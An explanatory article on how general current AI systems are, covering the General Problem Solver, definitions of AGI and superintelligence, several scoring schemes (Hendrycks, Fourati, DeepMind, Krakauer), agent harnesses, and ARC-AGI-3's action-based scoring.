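# AI systems as general problem-solvers, and how near they are to surpassing humans

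## What general problem-solving and human-surpassing AI mean

A general problem-solver is a computer system that can solve complex problems of many kinds, including kinds its builders did not prepare it for. Researchers have pursued the idea since the 1950s, and most now call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that surpasses people across nearly all of those tasks and, on some definitions, large organisations of people too. Neither term has a settled definition, so two people who disagree about when AGI will come may have different systems in mind.

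### The General Problem Solver

The phrase goes back to the General Problem Solver, or GPS, a program whose first version Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1957. Newell and Simon (1958) described it the next year in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. It grew out of their earlier program for proving theorems in elementary logic. O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter from Peter Norvig's textbook on AI programming, sums up the ambition as one program that could solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem", and much of the later trouble came from the need for such a description.

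GPS treats a problem as a starting state, a goal state and a set of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, three disks of different sizes are stacked on the left of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the right peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A state is defined by which peg each disk is on, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. The only type of operator is moving a disk. Anderson (1993) describes an operator by its preconditions and its effect: the disk has to be on top of its peg and smaller than any disk on the destination peg, and the effect is that its location changes.

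To find a route from start to goal, GPS uses means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks for an operator that would remove it. If that operator's preconditions do not hold, meeting them becomes a new and smaller problem, which the program attacks in the same way. On the three-disk puzzle the method runs like this:

1. The most important difference is that the largest disk is on the left peg and belongs on the right. Moving it there would remove the difference, but two disks lie on top of it.
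2. The new subgoal is to put those two disks on the centre peg. The middle disk has to go first, and the small disk is in its way.
3. A further subgoal is to get the small disk off the middle one without blocking the centre peg. Nothing prevents this, so the small disk goes to the right peg, the middle disk to the centre, and the small disk on top of it.
4. The largest disk is now free and moves to the right peg.
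5. The next difference is the middle disk. The small disk moves aside to the left peg, the middle disk goes to the right, and the small disk follows.

That makes seven moves, the fewest possible, and the route passes through only 8 of the 27 states. According to course notes from UT Austin, working on differences should give the search a direction that blind trial and error lacks.

The method has two serious limits. One is that people had to write the representation for every new class of problem. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) shows how much work this took. The general core of GPS-2-2 used about 4,700 words of computer memory and contained nothing about any particular puzzle. Each class of problem needed its own "task environment", which held the operators, the routines for comparing two objects, a ranking of the differences, and a table matching differences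 to the operators likely to reduce them. Only two task environments were finished. The one for symbolic logic took 2,100 words, and the one for the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, about ferrying two groups safely across a river, took 900. The river puzzle's operators did not fit comfortably into the form used for logic, so it needed a special routine. The instructions for adding another environment run to twenty headings.

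The Hanoi example includes the same help, though it is easy to miss. The method went straight to the answer because somebody had already ranked the largest disk first. With the ranking reversed, the program would put the small disk on the right peg, find that it blocked the others, and have to move it again. Much of what looks like insight in the solution came from how the problem was described. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) addresses this issue directly.

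The other limit is the number of possible paths. If ten operators apply at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps and a hundred billion billion of twenty. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion. Means-ends analysis reduces the number of branches, but only to the extent that the ranked differences are a good guide, and many problems require moving away from the goal before moving towards it (in the river puzzle, somebody has to row the boat back). GPS solved small formal puzzles but not real-world problems. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly worked on finding and overcoming the inflexibilities of GPS and its sister programs, which led in his last decade to a system named Soar.

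In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) defined "general intelligent action" as the scope of intelligence seen in people, meaning behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of the environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. They also remarked that when a task is limited in scope, someone can accurately foresee all its variations. GPS lacked this foresight and relied on people, who framed each problem, supplied the knowledge of which operators helped, and wrote the routine that checked whether the goal had been reached. One useful measure of any later system is therefore how much of the framing, learning and checking it does for itself.

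### Models, agents and the software around them

Most of today's candidates for a general problem-solver are built around a language model, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across all the text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions, so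 that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a passage. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers the seemingly narrow skill of predicting the next word special, because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

A user describes the problem to such a model in ordinary words, and the rest has to come from the model's training. This is a large change from GPS, which needed someone to write a task environment. But people still do some of the framing, and seeing where they do it requires looking at the parts of a working system separately.

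Suppose a company wants an AI system to fix a bug in its software. The *model* is the trained network alone, without tools or memory. It can read code and propose a change, but it cannot open a file. The *harness* is the software around the model that shows it the files, carries out the actions it chooses and selects what stays in its *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. This selection is necessary because the company's code may be far longer than the window. An *agent* is a model and harness running in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the bug is fixed. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. Here it would be the company's test suite, and in mathematics it might be a program that checks proofs line by line.

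The General Problem Solver (GPS) had a forerunner of the modern harness, a component Newell named the Experimenter, which converted the inputs, presented the problem and recorded the run. In his sample logic problem, about 35,600 cycles of computation ran before the trace of the problem-solving began.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour judging an AI system as a whole rather than the model alone. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and testing the model alone would reveal little about how the product performs in use. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, rather as if a person became cleverer on being handed a calculator. This problem is greatest when the harness was built for one kind of task. Such a harness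 can do much the same job as a hand-written GPS task environment, so a high score with it is weaker evidence of generality than the same score with a harness used for every task.

### Competing definitions of AGI

The ambition to build AGI is older than the term, which Burnell and colleagues trace to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which gave it a different meaning. OpenAI's 2018 charter brought economic value into the definition. François Chollet, whose ideas guide the ARC Prize Foundation's tests, argued in 2019 that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not in how many it has. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition that draws on psychologists' models of human cognitive ability. Legg calls the lower end of the scale "minimal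 AGI", and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report he co-wrote, uses AGI in this sense.

| Definition | What the system has to do | Compared with | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Acquire and reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence | The human brain, in complexity and speed | Counts where the operation needs intelligence |
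| Goertzel and Legg | Solve varied complex problems with some self-understanding and self-control, and learn to solve problems unknown when it was created | No stated human level | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Act with high autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work | People doing that work | Not excluded |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Human learning | Not excluded |
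| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | One well-educated adult | Excluded |
| Legg's minimal AGI, as Genewein and colleagues use it | Reach roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks | The median person | Excluded |

The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A system prepared in advance by its developers for most paid occupations might satisfy OpenAI's charter without learning anything new, but it would fail Chollet's test. A system that learns quickly but knows little might do well by Chollet's standard and still be of no use to an employer. The charter's threshold also changes with the economy, since the work people will pay for changes as machines take over parts of it. Goertzel and Legg's wording is closest to the idea of a general problem-solver, because it explicitly includes problems that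 nobody had in mind when the system was built.

Some of the confusion comes from treating generality and level of ability as one scale. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas emphasizes generality and says AGI arrived with language. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, favors a standard closer to Chollet's efficiency and objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet.

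### Typical adult, best expert, large organisation

"Human level" may mean the ability of a typical adult, of the best expert in each field, or of a large organisation of experts, and these differ widely.

The typical adult is the standard for minimal AGI. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. To meet the standard, the system would have to beat the sample's median in all ten of the mental faculties they list, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Today's models are already far better than most people at some tasks, so by the time their weakest abilities reached the median, their strongest would probably be well above it. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

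Matching the best expert in every field is much harder, and no human does it, because the standard combines the strengths of thousands of people. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, but it could still fall well short of this standard, since a person can outscore 99% of adults and be far less able than a leading mathematician or surgeon. They also caution that no practical sample captures the full extent of human ability. Some writers would call expert performance in every field superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept that it is arguably a form of superintelligence, but place it between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

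Under this definition, an ASI must reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time, which means delivering hundreds of thousands of person-years of skilled work in a year or less. This has to hold across virtually every domain, so a champion Go program does not qualify. The definition specifies 2010 technology because people with unlimited time and modern tools could first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem. The comparison is with an organisation rather than a single genius because one AI system may run as millions of copies at once, and it is unclear whether to count these as an individual or a crowd.

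Nothing in theory marks off these levels. The authors have in mind a measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter devised in 2007, which scores an agent π by its results in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers all environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds K in every case. The score is useful for showing intelligence as a continuous scale on which the human level has no special place. As Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point."

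Definitions differ on whether physical work counts. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure cognitive ability. Genewein and colleagues limit AGI to cognitive tasks and set aside progress in robotics, but their ASI has to excel in virtually all domains of human activity, which on a plain reading includes physical work. Burnell and colleagues count motor movements among the outputs a system should be able to produce. A system that matched people at every kind of desk work but could not install a boiler would be an AGI by Hendrycks's and Legg's definitions. Under OpenAI's charter, whether it qualified would depend on how much economically valuable work is physical.

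## Measuring how general an AI system is

Any judgement of how general an AI system is depends on both how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI framework, a grid with performance on one axis and breadth on the other. The performance levels are based on percentiles of human ability, and breadth runs from narrow to general. The chess program Stockfish is at the top for performance but at the narrow end for breadth, while the first large language models are general but near the bottom for performance.

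Placing a real system on the grid requires a set of tasks that covers human thinking and a record of how people do on them. Burnell and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems with a scoring rule) are inadequate in both respects. They make the same criticism of a detailed hundred-point test that a group led by Dan Hendrycks published in October 2025.

### Ten domains worth ten points each

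*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory sorts mental abilities into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. Psychologists developed it using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, though some psychologists dispute it. The paper derives ten domains from the broad abilities and makes each worth 10% of the total score, so a score of 100% means AGI by its definition.

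| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, other people's beliefs, planning, adapting | 0% | 7% |
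| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in the moment | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling new material in a later session | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly from stored knowledge, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
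| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting, comparing, moving a pointer | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The scheme is a list of tasks, many with pass marks. Anyone can run it by hand, and testers can substitute better tests as they appear. A model earns full marks for arithmetic if it scores more than 95% on GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic word problems, without having memorised the answers. For full marks in science, it needs the top grade in two of three Advanced Placement science exams, which American pupils take at school for college credit.

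The reasoning tests come more directly from psychology. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and supplies the missing one. The authors keep two private sets of these puzzles and present them both as pictures and in words. In each form, a result below the median person earns nothing, a result from the 50th to the 90th percentile earns one point, and anything higher earns two. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, worth one point, has the test-taker sort cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, and notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 did not earn that point. (ARC-AGI-3, a later test built from unfamiliar interactive environments, examines a related skill.)

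GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Ten of those points come from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 as tested scored zero, so the increase reflects new kinds of input as well as better handling of text. Both scores date from October 2025.

### An uneven profile, and two kinds of zero

GPT-5 scores full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a profile no healthy adult has. Researchers call such a profile "jagged", meaning that it combines great strength on some tasks with weakness on others that people find easy.

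The memory result depends on a strict testing rule. The tester gives the model something new, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story or a procedure for cleaning up data. After the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other activity, the tester opens a new session with external tools switched off and checks what the model has kept. GPT-5 scored zero. Its weights do not change after training, and the contents of its context window are lost when the session ends.

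Without the new-session rule, a model with a long context window could pass by keeping everything in its context. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases like this, where a system uses a strength to make up for a missing ability. Another example is searching the web to compensate for unreliable recall. They consider long contexts expensive to run and unworkable for tasks that accumulate information over weeks, and suggest that lasting memory may need a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

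Some of the other zeros in the detailed results reflect missed thresholds rather than a complete lack of ability. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning because full marks require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, and the scheme gives no partial credit. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of one of these benchmarks, a spatial reasoning test called SPACE. The earlier GPT-4o had scored 43.8%, and people average 88.9%, so GPT-5 had closed more than half the gap to the human average in about fifteen months. The mark for avoiding invented facts also depends on a threshold, an error rate below 5% on a set of obscure factual questions. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%, but a model that reduced this to 6% would still score zero.

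Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, while ordinary engineering will probably fix the other weaknesses. Khoja, who co-wrote the scoring scheme, gives even odds that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Perfect scores in the other nine domains add up to only 90%, so such a model would also need more than half the points for memory storage.

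### How the scores add up

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. A system that scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 81%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero. The choice between the two means depends on whether the other abilities can replace the missing one.

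Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that they often cannot replace it, because reasoning relies on working memory and learning relies on long-term memory. He puts both kinds of average into one formula:

AGI_p = [ (1/n) Σ max(s_i, ε)^p ]^(1/p)

Here *s_i* is the score in domain *i* as a fraction of full marks, *n* is the number of domains, and *p* sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. The harmonic mean is calculated from the average of the scores' reciprocals, so one very low score, which has a large reciprocal, lowers the result sharply. The constant ε is a floor of one millionth that replaces any zero so that the formula still works. To get a single figure, Fourati averages AGI_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

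| Setting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table of domains.)

The drop from 58% to 24% shows the effect of the missing memory, but the exact figure deserves little weight. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% would be zero without the floor, ε. The same floor lifts the example of nine scores at 90% and one at zero from 0% to about 23%. Because ε enters the product once and the formula takes a tenth root, a floor a thousand times smaller would cut GPT-5's 16% to 8%, with no change in the model. Fourati also applies geometric means within the domains and finds that GPT-5's visual score falls almost to zero. That calculation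 treats a missed pass mark as a complete lack of ability, which the SPACE result contradicts.

Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but this is weak support because two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. His other trial, which applied the formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, is more informative. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, but none of the benchmarks tested whether a model retains anything after a session ends. Fourati acknowledges that a stricter average can penalise a weakness only if someone has tested for it.

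The formula is more useful for showing where improvement would matter. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points and its geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the scores for each domain alongside the total.

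### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 has no total score. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and suppressing the wrong response. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. They do not count speed as a faculty, since it depends partly on hardware, but they would measure it throughout.

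Under the protocol, testers first give the system many tasks for each of the ten faculties. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the share of the sample that the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. The profile would show, for example, that a system is at the 95th percentile for reasoning but the 5th for learning.

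The questions should come from private sets that no developer could have trained on, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower a score. Every estimate needs a margin of error, because an AI system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

A profile only partly avoids the problem of averages. Testers still have to combine many tasks into a single score for each ability, such as memory or reasoning, and a strong result on one task can hide a failure on another. The paper mentions simple aggregation and a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is as options, but doesn't choose between them.

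The two schemes differ most over tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch them off for many of their tests, while Burnell and colleagues would leave built-in tools on. An agent whose harness saves notes to a file between sessions could score zero for storage if the tester treats the file as an external tool, but do well on memory if the file counts as part of the system. Someone deciding whether to use the product mostly needs the second result, because it would describe what the product retains. The first would describe what the model alone retains, which is what someone studying whether machines can learn as people do needs to know.

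Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests a system's memory if it has no web access, and its ability to search if it does. Burnell and colleagues would give human participants the same tools, which keeps the comparison fair, but the question would still test search instead of memory.

So far this is a proposal. The paper gives no scores for real systems, and its example profiles are of hypothetical ones. It reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which the researchers say they are working with academics to fill. They also want trials on complete pieces of real work, which a cognitive profile cannot replace. Measurements of time horizons, the length of task a system can finish, come closer to such trials.

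### Whether the scores rise together

In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to a pattern Charles Spearman observed in 1904, that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still argue over whether *g* is a real capacity in the mind or only a summary of the correlations between test scores.

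Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough results to compare, and all 28 pairs among them were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82 (1 is perfect). He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that accounts for the most variation between models. Across the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, one combination accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people.

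The pattern seems to weaken over time. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding and two levels of mathematics, the main component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. The figure fell to 80% for April to September 2024 and to 64% after that. In this last period, developers began releasing models that work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer sees signs of a second factor that separates depth of search from breadth of recall.

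That decline is only a lead for further work, because the last group has just four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the main component had to account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were. The high earlier figures are also doubtful. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so newer models are better at everything, which produces a correlation even if the skills are unrelated. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies tune them for well-known benchmarks. Krakauer cites a study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which found a smaller common factor of about 66%. They preferred to call it achievement, since the benchmarks seemed to test acquired knowledge more than the ability to handle new problems.

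A common factor also cannot reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model scores zero on memory storage, that test doesn't affect the analysis because its scores don't vary. Models could therefore show an almost perfect general factor and still lack an ability that every adult has.

### Human tests and machine test-takers

A short intelligence test is informative about a person because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Someone who solves Raven's matrices easily, for example, will probably learn a new job quickly. Nobody has established that this inference works for AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this for on-the-spot reasoning, and they weight all ten domains equally partly because they do not know which matter most in a machine.

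The same mistake can also have different causes in a person and an AI system. GPT-4 scored zero on recognising letters within words, which includes counting the letter "r" in "raspberry". In an adult, that score would suggest serious trouble with reading, but GPT-4 earned full marks for writing essays. It receives text as tokens, without direct access to the letters inside them. Its weakness with letters is real but predicts very little about the rest of its reading and writing.

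Visual puzzles have a similar problem, because a model can score poorly when it misreads the picture, even if it could reason through the puzzle. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. In another trial, an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' scores fell sharply, though people would hardly notice the difference. For these models, the puzzles had largely become a test of perception. The low scores still matter, since a system that cannot read a diagram will fail at work that involves diagrams. But a developer who attributes them to weak reasoning might try to fix the wrong part of the system. Giving the same puzzle in both words and pictures, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, helps separate failures of perception from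 failures of reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues try to avoid the difficulty by judging what a system accomplishes, not how it does it. That works for describing performance on the tested tasks, but predicting performance elsewhere still requires evidence that each faculty matters in real work. They say much of this research remains to be done.

The other serious objection is that models may have seen the questions, or close copies of them, during training. Much of the hundred-point test uses public benchmarks and past exams. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some companies train on material very similar to the tests, and they advise rewording questions or writing new ones that call for the same skill. Rewording reveals when a model has memorised particular answers, but it is less likely to reveal that a model was trained on thousands of similar problems. A high score may therefore not show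 that a system can handle new kinds of problem.

Leaked questions would probably inflate scores most in knowledge, reading and mathematics, where GPT-5 scored highest, because these domains have the most public test material. Long-term storage scores are much harder to inflate, because the tester can make up a phone number or story after training has ended. If contamination has distorted GPT-5's profile, it has probably raised those high scores without changing the lowest ones.

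## Joining a model, memory and tools into one problem-solver

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage with its tools switched off, but few people use a model that way. The products they use run the model in a loop, give it tools and keep records for it. These systems can finish jobs that the model could not start alone. Their scores are also harder to compare, because they depend on which parts a team attaches.

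### The agent loop

An agent works in turns. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, write one turn as three equations:

(r_t, k_t, x_t) = π(c_t)

o_t = E(k_t, x_t)

c_(t+1) = c_t ⊕ (r_t, k_t, x_t, o_t)

Here c_t is the context at turn *t*, everything the model can read. From it, the model π produces a written response r, a choice of tool k, and the arguments x for that tool, such as a file name or a search term. The harness then runs the tool (E) and gets back an output o. It adds the response, the tool call and the output to the end of the context (⊕), and the next turn begins. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer.

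Suppose an online shop charges the wrong price when a customer enters a discount code, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The starting context, c_0, holds the harness's general instructions, a list of the tools and the owner's request.

| Turn | Response | Tool and arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | See what fails | Run the tests | 1 of 40 fails: 10% off a price of 100 gives 110, should give 90 |
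| 1 | The discount seems to be added on; find the code | Search for "discount" | Line 12 of the pricing file: price × (1 + discount) |
| 2 | The sign is wrong | Change line 12 to price × (1 − discount) | Saved |
| 3 | Check the change | Run the tests | All 40 pass |
| 4 | Report to the owner that the price is fixed | None | Loop ends |

The model's weights are the same at turn 4 as at turn 0. All the information it has gathered about the shop is in the context, so if the output of turn 1 had been dropped from the context before turn 2, the model could not have identified which line to change. A bug like this takes five turns to fix, but harder jobs take hundreds, and then the context becomes a problem.

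Every turn makes the context longer, and the model processes the whole context each time. If each turn adds *m* tokens, a job of *T* turns requires processing roughly mT²/2 tokens, so ten times as many turns requires about a hundred times as much processing. Harnesses can reduce this by storing intermediate results. Models also reason less well as the context grows, according to several studies cited by Piriyakulkij and colleagues.

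### What each part adds

*Code execution* lets the model hand work that must be exact to a program. In the shop example, running the tests showed that the change worked, which the model could otherwise only have predicted. A program can also count, search or simulate thousands of cases without making a mistake, while a language model has to write out the same work token by token.

*Retrieval* brings text into the context when the model needs it. The search at turn 1 returned one line instead of the shop's entire code. Without retrieval, somebody would have to paste in all the files, which may not fit in the context, or the model would have to guess. But a search can miss relevant text. If the original programmer had written "rebate", a search for "discount" would have found nothing.

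*Written notes* are text that the model chooses to save and that the harness shows to it again later. They remain available after older material drops out of the context, and some harnesses keep them from one session to the next. But the model has to judge in advance what it will need.

*Retained reasoning* is less obvious. Current models usually write private reasoning before each response, and some harnesses delete it after the turn, keeping only the response and the tool call. A model may write a page of reasoning that rules out three other causes before it responds "the sign is wrong". If the harness deletes that page, the model may consider all three again on the next turn.

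When the context has nearly reached its limit, *compaction* replaces the long history with a summary. The simpler alternative, rolling truncation, deletes the oldest messages and so loses the beginning of the job, where the agent often made its most useful discoveries. Compaction keeps the main points but loses whatever the summary leaves out, and the model can't easily tell what is missing.

A harness can also keep the main context short by starting a second copy of the model with a fresh context, giving it one subtask and taking back only the answer. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried this on 64 long tasks. With the stronger models, it reduced the largest context on more than 80% of tasks, though it used more tokens overall. It only gave better results than loading the same instructions into the main context when those instructions clearly specified each subtask's inputs and outputs.

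### ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions

The clearest test of how well these parts work together is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The board is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the board changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

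Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. The foundation breaks the task into four abilities:

- *Exploration* is acting in order to get information, since the game volunteers very little.
- *Modelling* is turning what happened into rules that predict what will happen next.
- *Goal-setting* is working out which situation would count as winning.
- *Planning and execution* means finding a series of moves that gets there, and changing it when the game does something unexpected.

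The designers tried to keep out anything a player could know from elsewhere. The games have no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on ideas such as objects persisting, things falling and some objects pursuing goals. A new game also had to differ from the existing ones. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. To rule out luck, they required that random key presses win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for tutorials (the chance in one is 1 in 355).

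Twenty-five of the games are public and deliberately easier. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test companies' models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks, and its official scores come from these games. The last 55 are for a prize competition, and almost nobody sees them.

### Scoring by the number of actions

Finishing a level is only part of the score. The rest depends on how many actions the player took, in keeping with Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning. For a level *l* that people typically finish in h_l actions and the AI system finishes in a_l, the level score is

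S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²)

A system that matches people gets 100%. One that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A faster system can earn up to 115%, and the limit stops a lucky shortcut on one level from distorting the result. (The equation printed in the paper applies the square after the limit, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum.)

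The score for a game with *n* levels, of which the system finishes the first *k*, is

E = min( Σ_(l≤k) l / Σ_(l≤n) l , Σ_(l≤k) l·S_l / Σ_(l≤n) l )

Level 2 therefore counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The first term prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. In a game of six levels, the weights add up to 21. If a system matches people on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and gets stuck on the fifth, its weighted total is 1 + 2 + 3 + (4 × 0.25) = 7, so it scores 7/21, or 33%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

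Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning or tool calls, so a system can simulate a thousand moves privately, play the best one and use only one action. To limit costs, the foundation stops a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn 4% at most. That is true of the level itself, but a system stopped on level 2 also never reaches the later levels, which are worth much more.

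### How "humans solve 100%" fits with an average of 48%

The human figures come from paid sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game finished. People played each game once, without instructions, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

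A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of its testers (usually about ten) finished every level. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games follows from this rule, so it can be true even if most people fail many of them. On the public games, testers finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of fourteen finished bp35.

OpenAI calculated from the same logs that the average tester would score about 48%. This is higher than 42% because people who gave up still earned credit for the levels they had finished. It is far below 100% partly because the human standard, h, is the median among only the people who finished the level, so those who got stuck lower the average score without changing the standard. The scoring also penalizes slowness more than it rewards speed. Someone who takes half the standard number of actions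 gets 115% and someone who takes twice the number gets 25%, for an average of 70%.

A score of 100% therefore corresponds to a composite player who never gets stuck and is about as quick as the typical finisher. Very few real people would manage it. The standard was originally stricter, because h was the second-best player's count. ARC Prize later changed h to the median and raised the level maximum from 100% to 115%, but together these changes added only about half a percentage point to scores. The estimate of 48% applies to the public games, and the average person would probably score lower on the harder semi-private ones.

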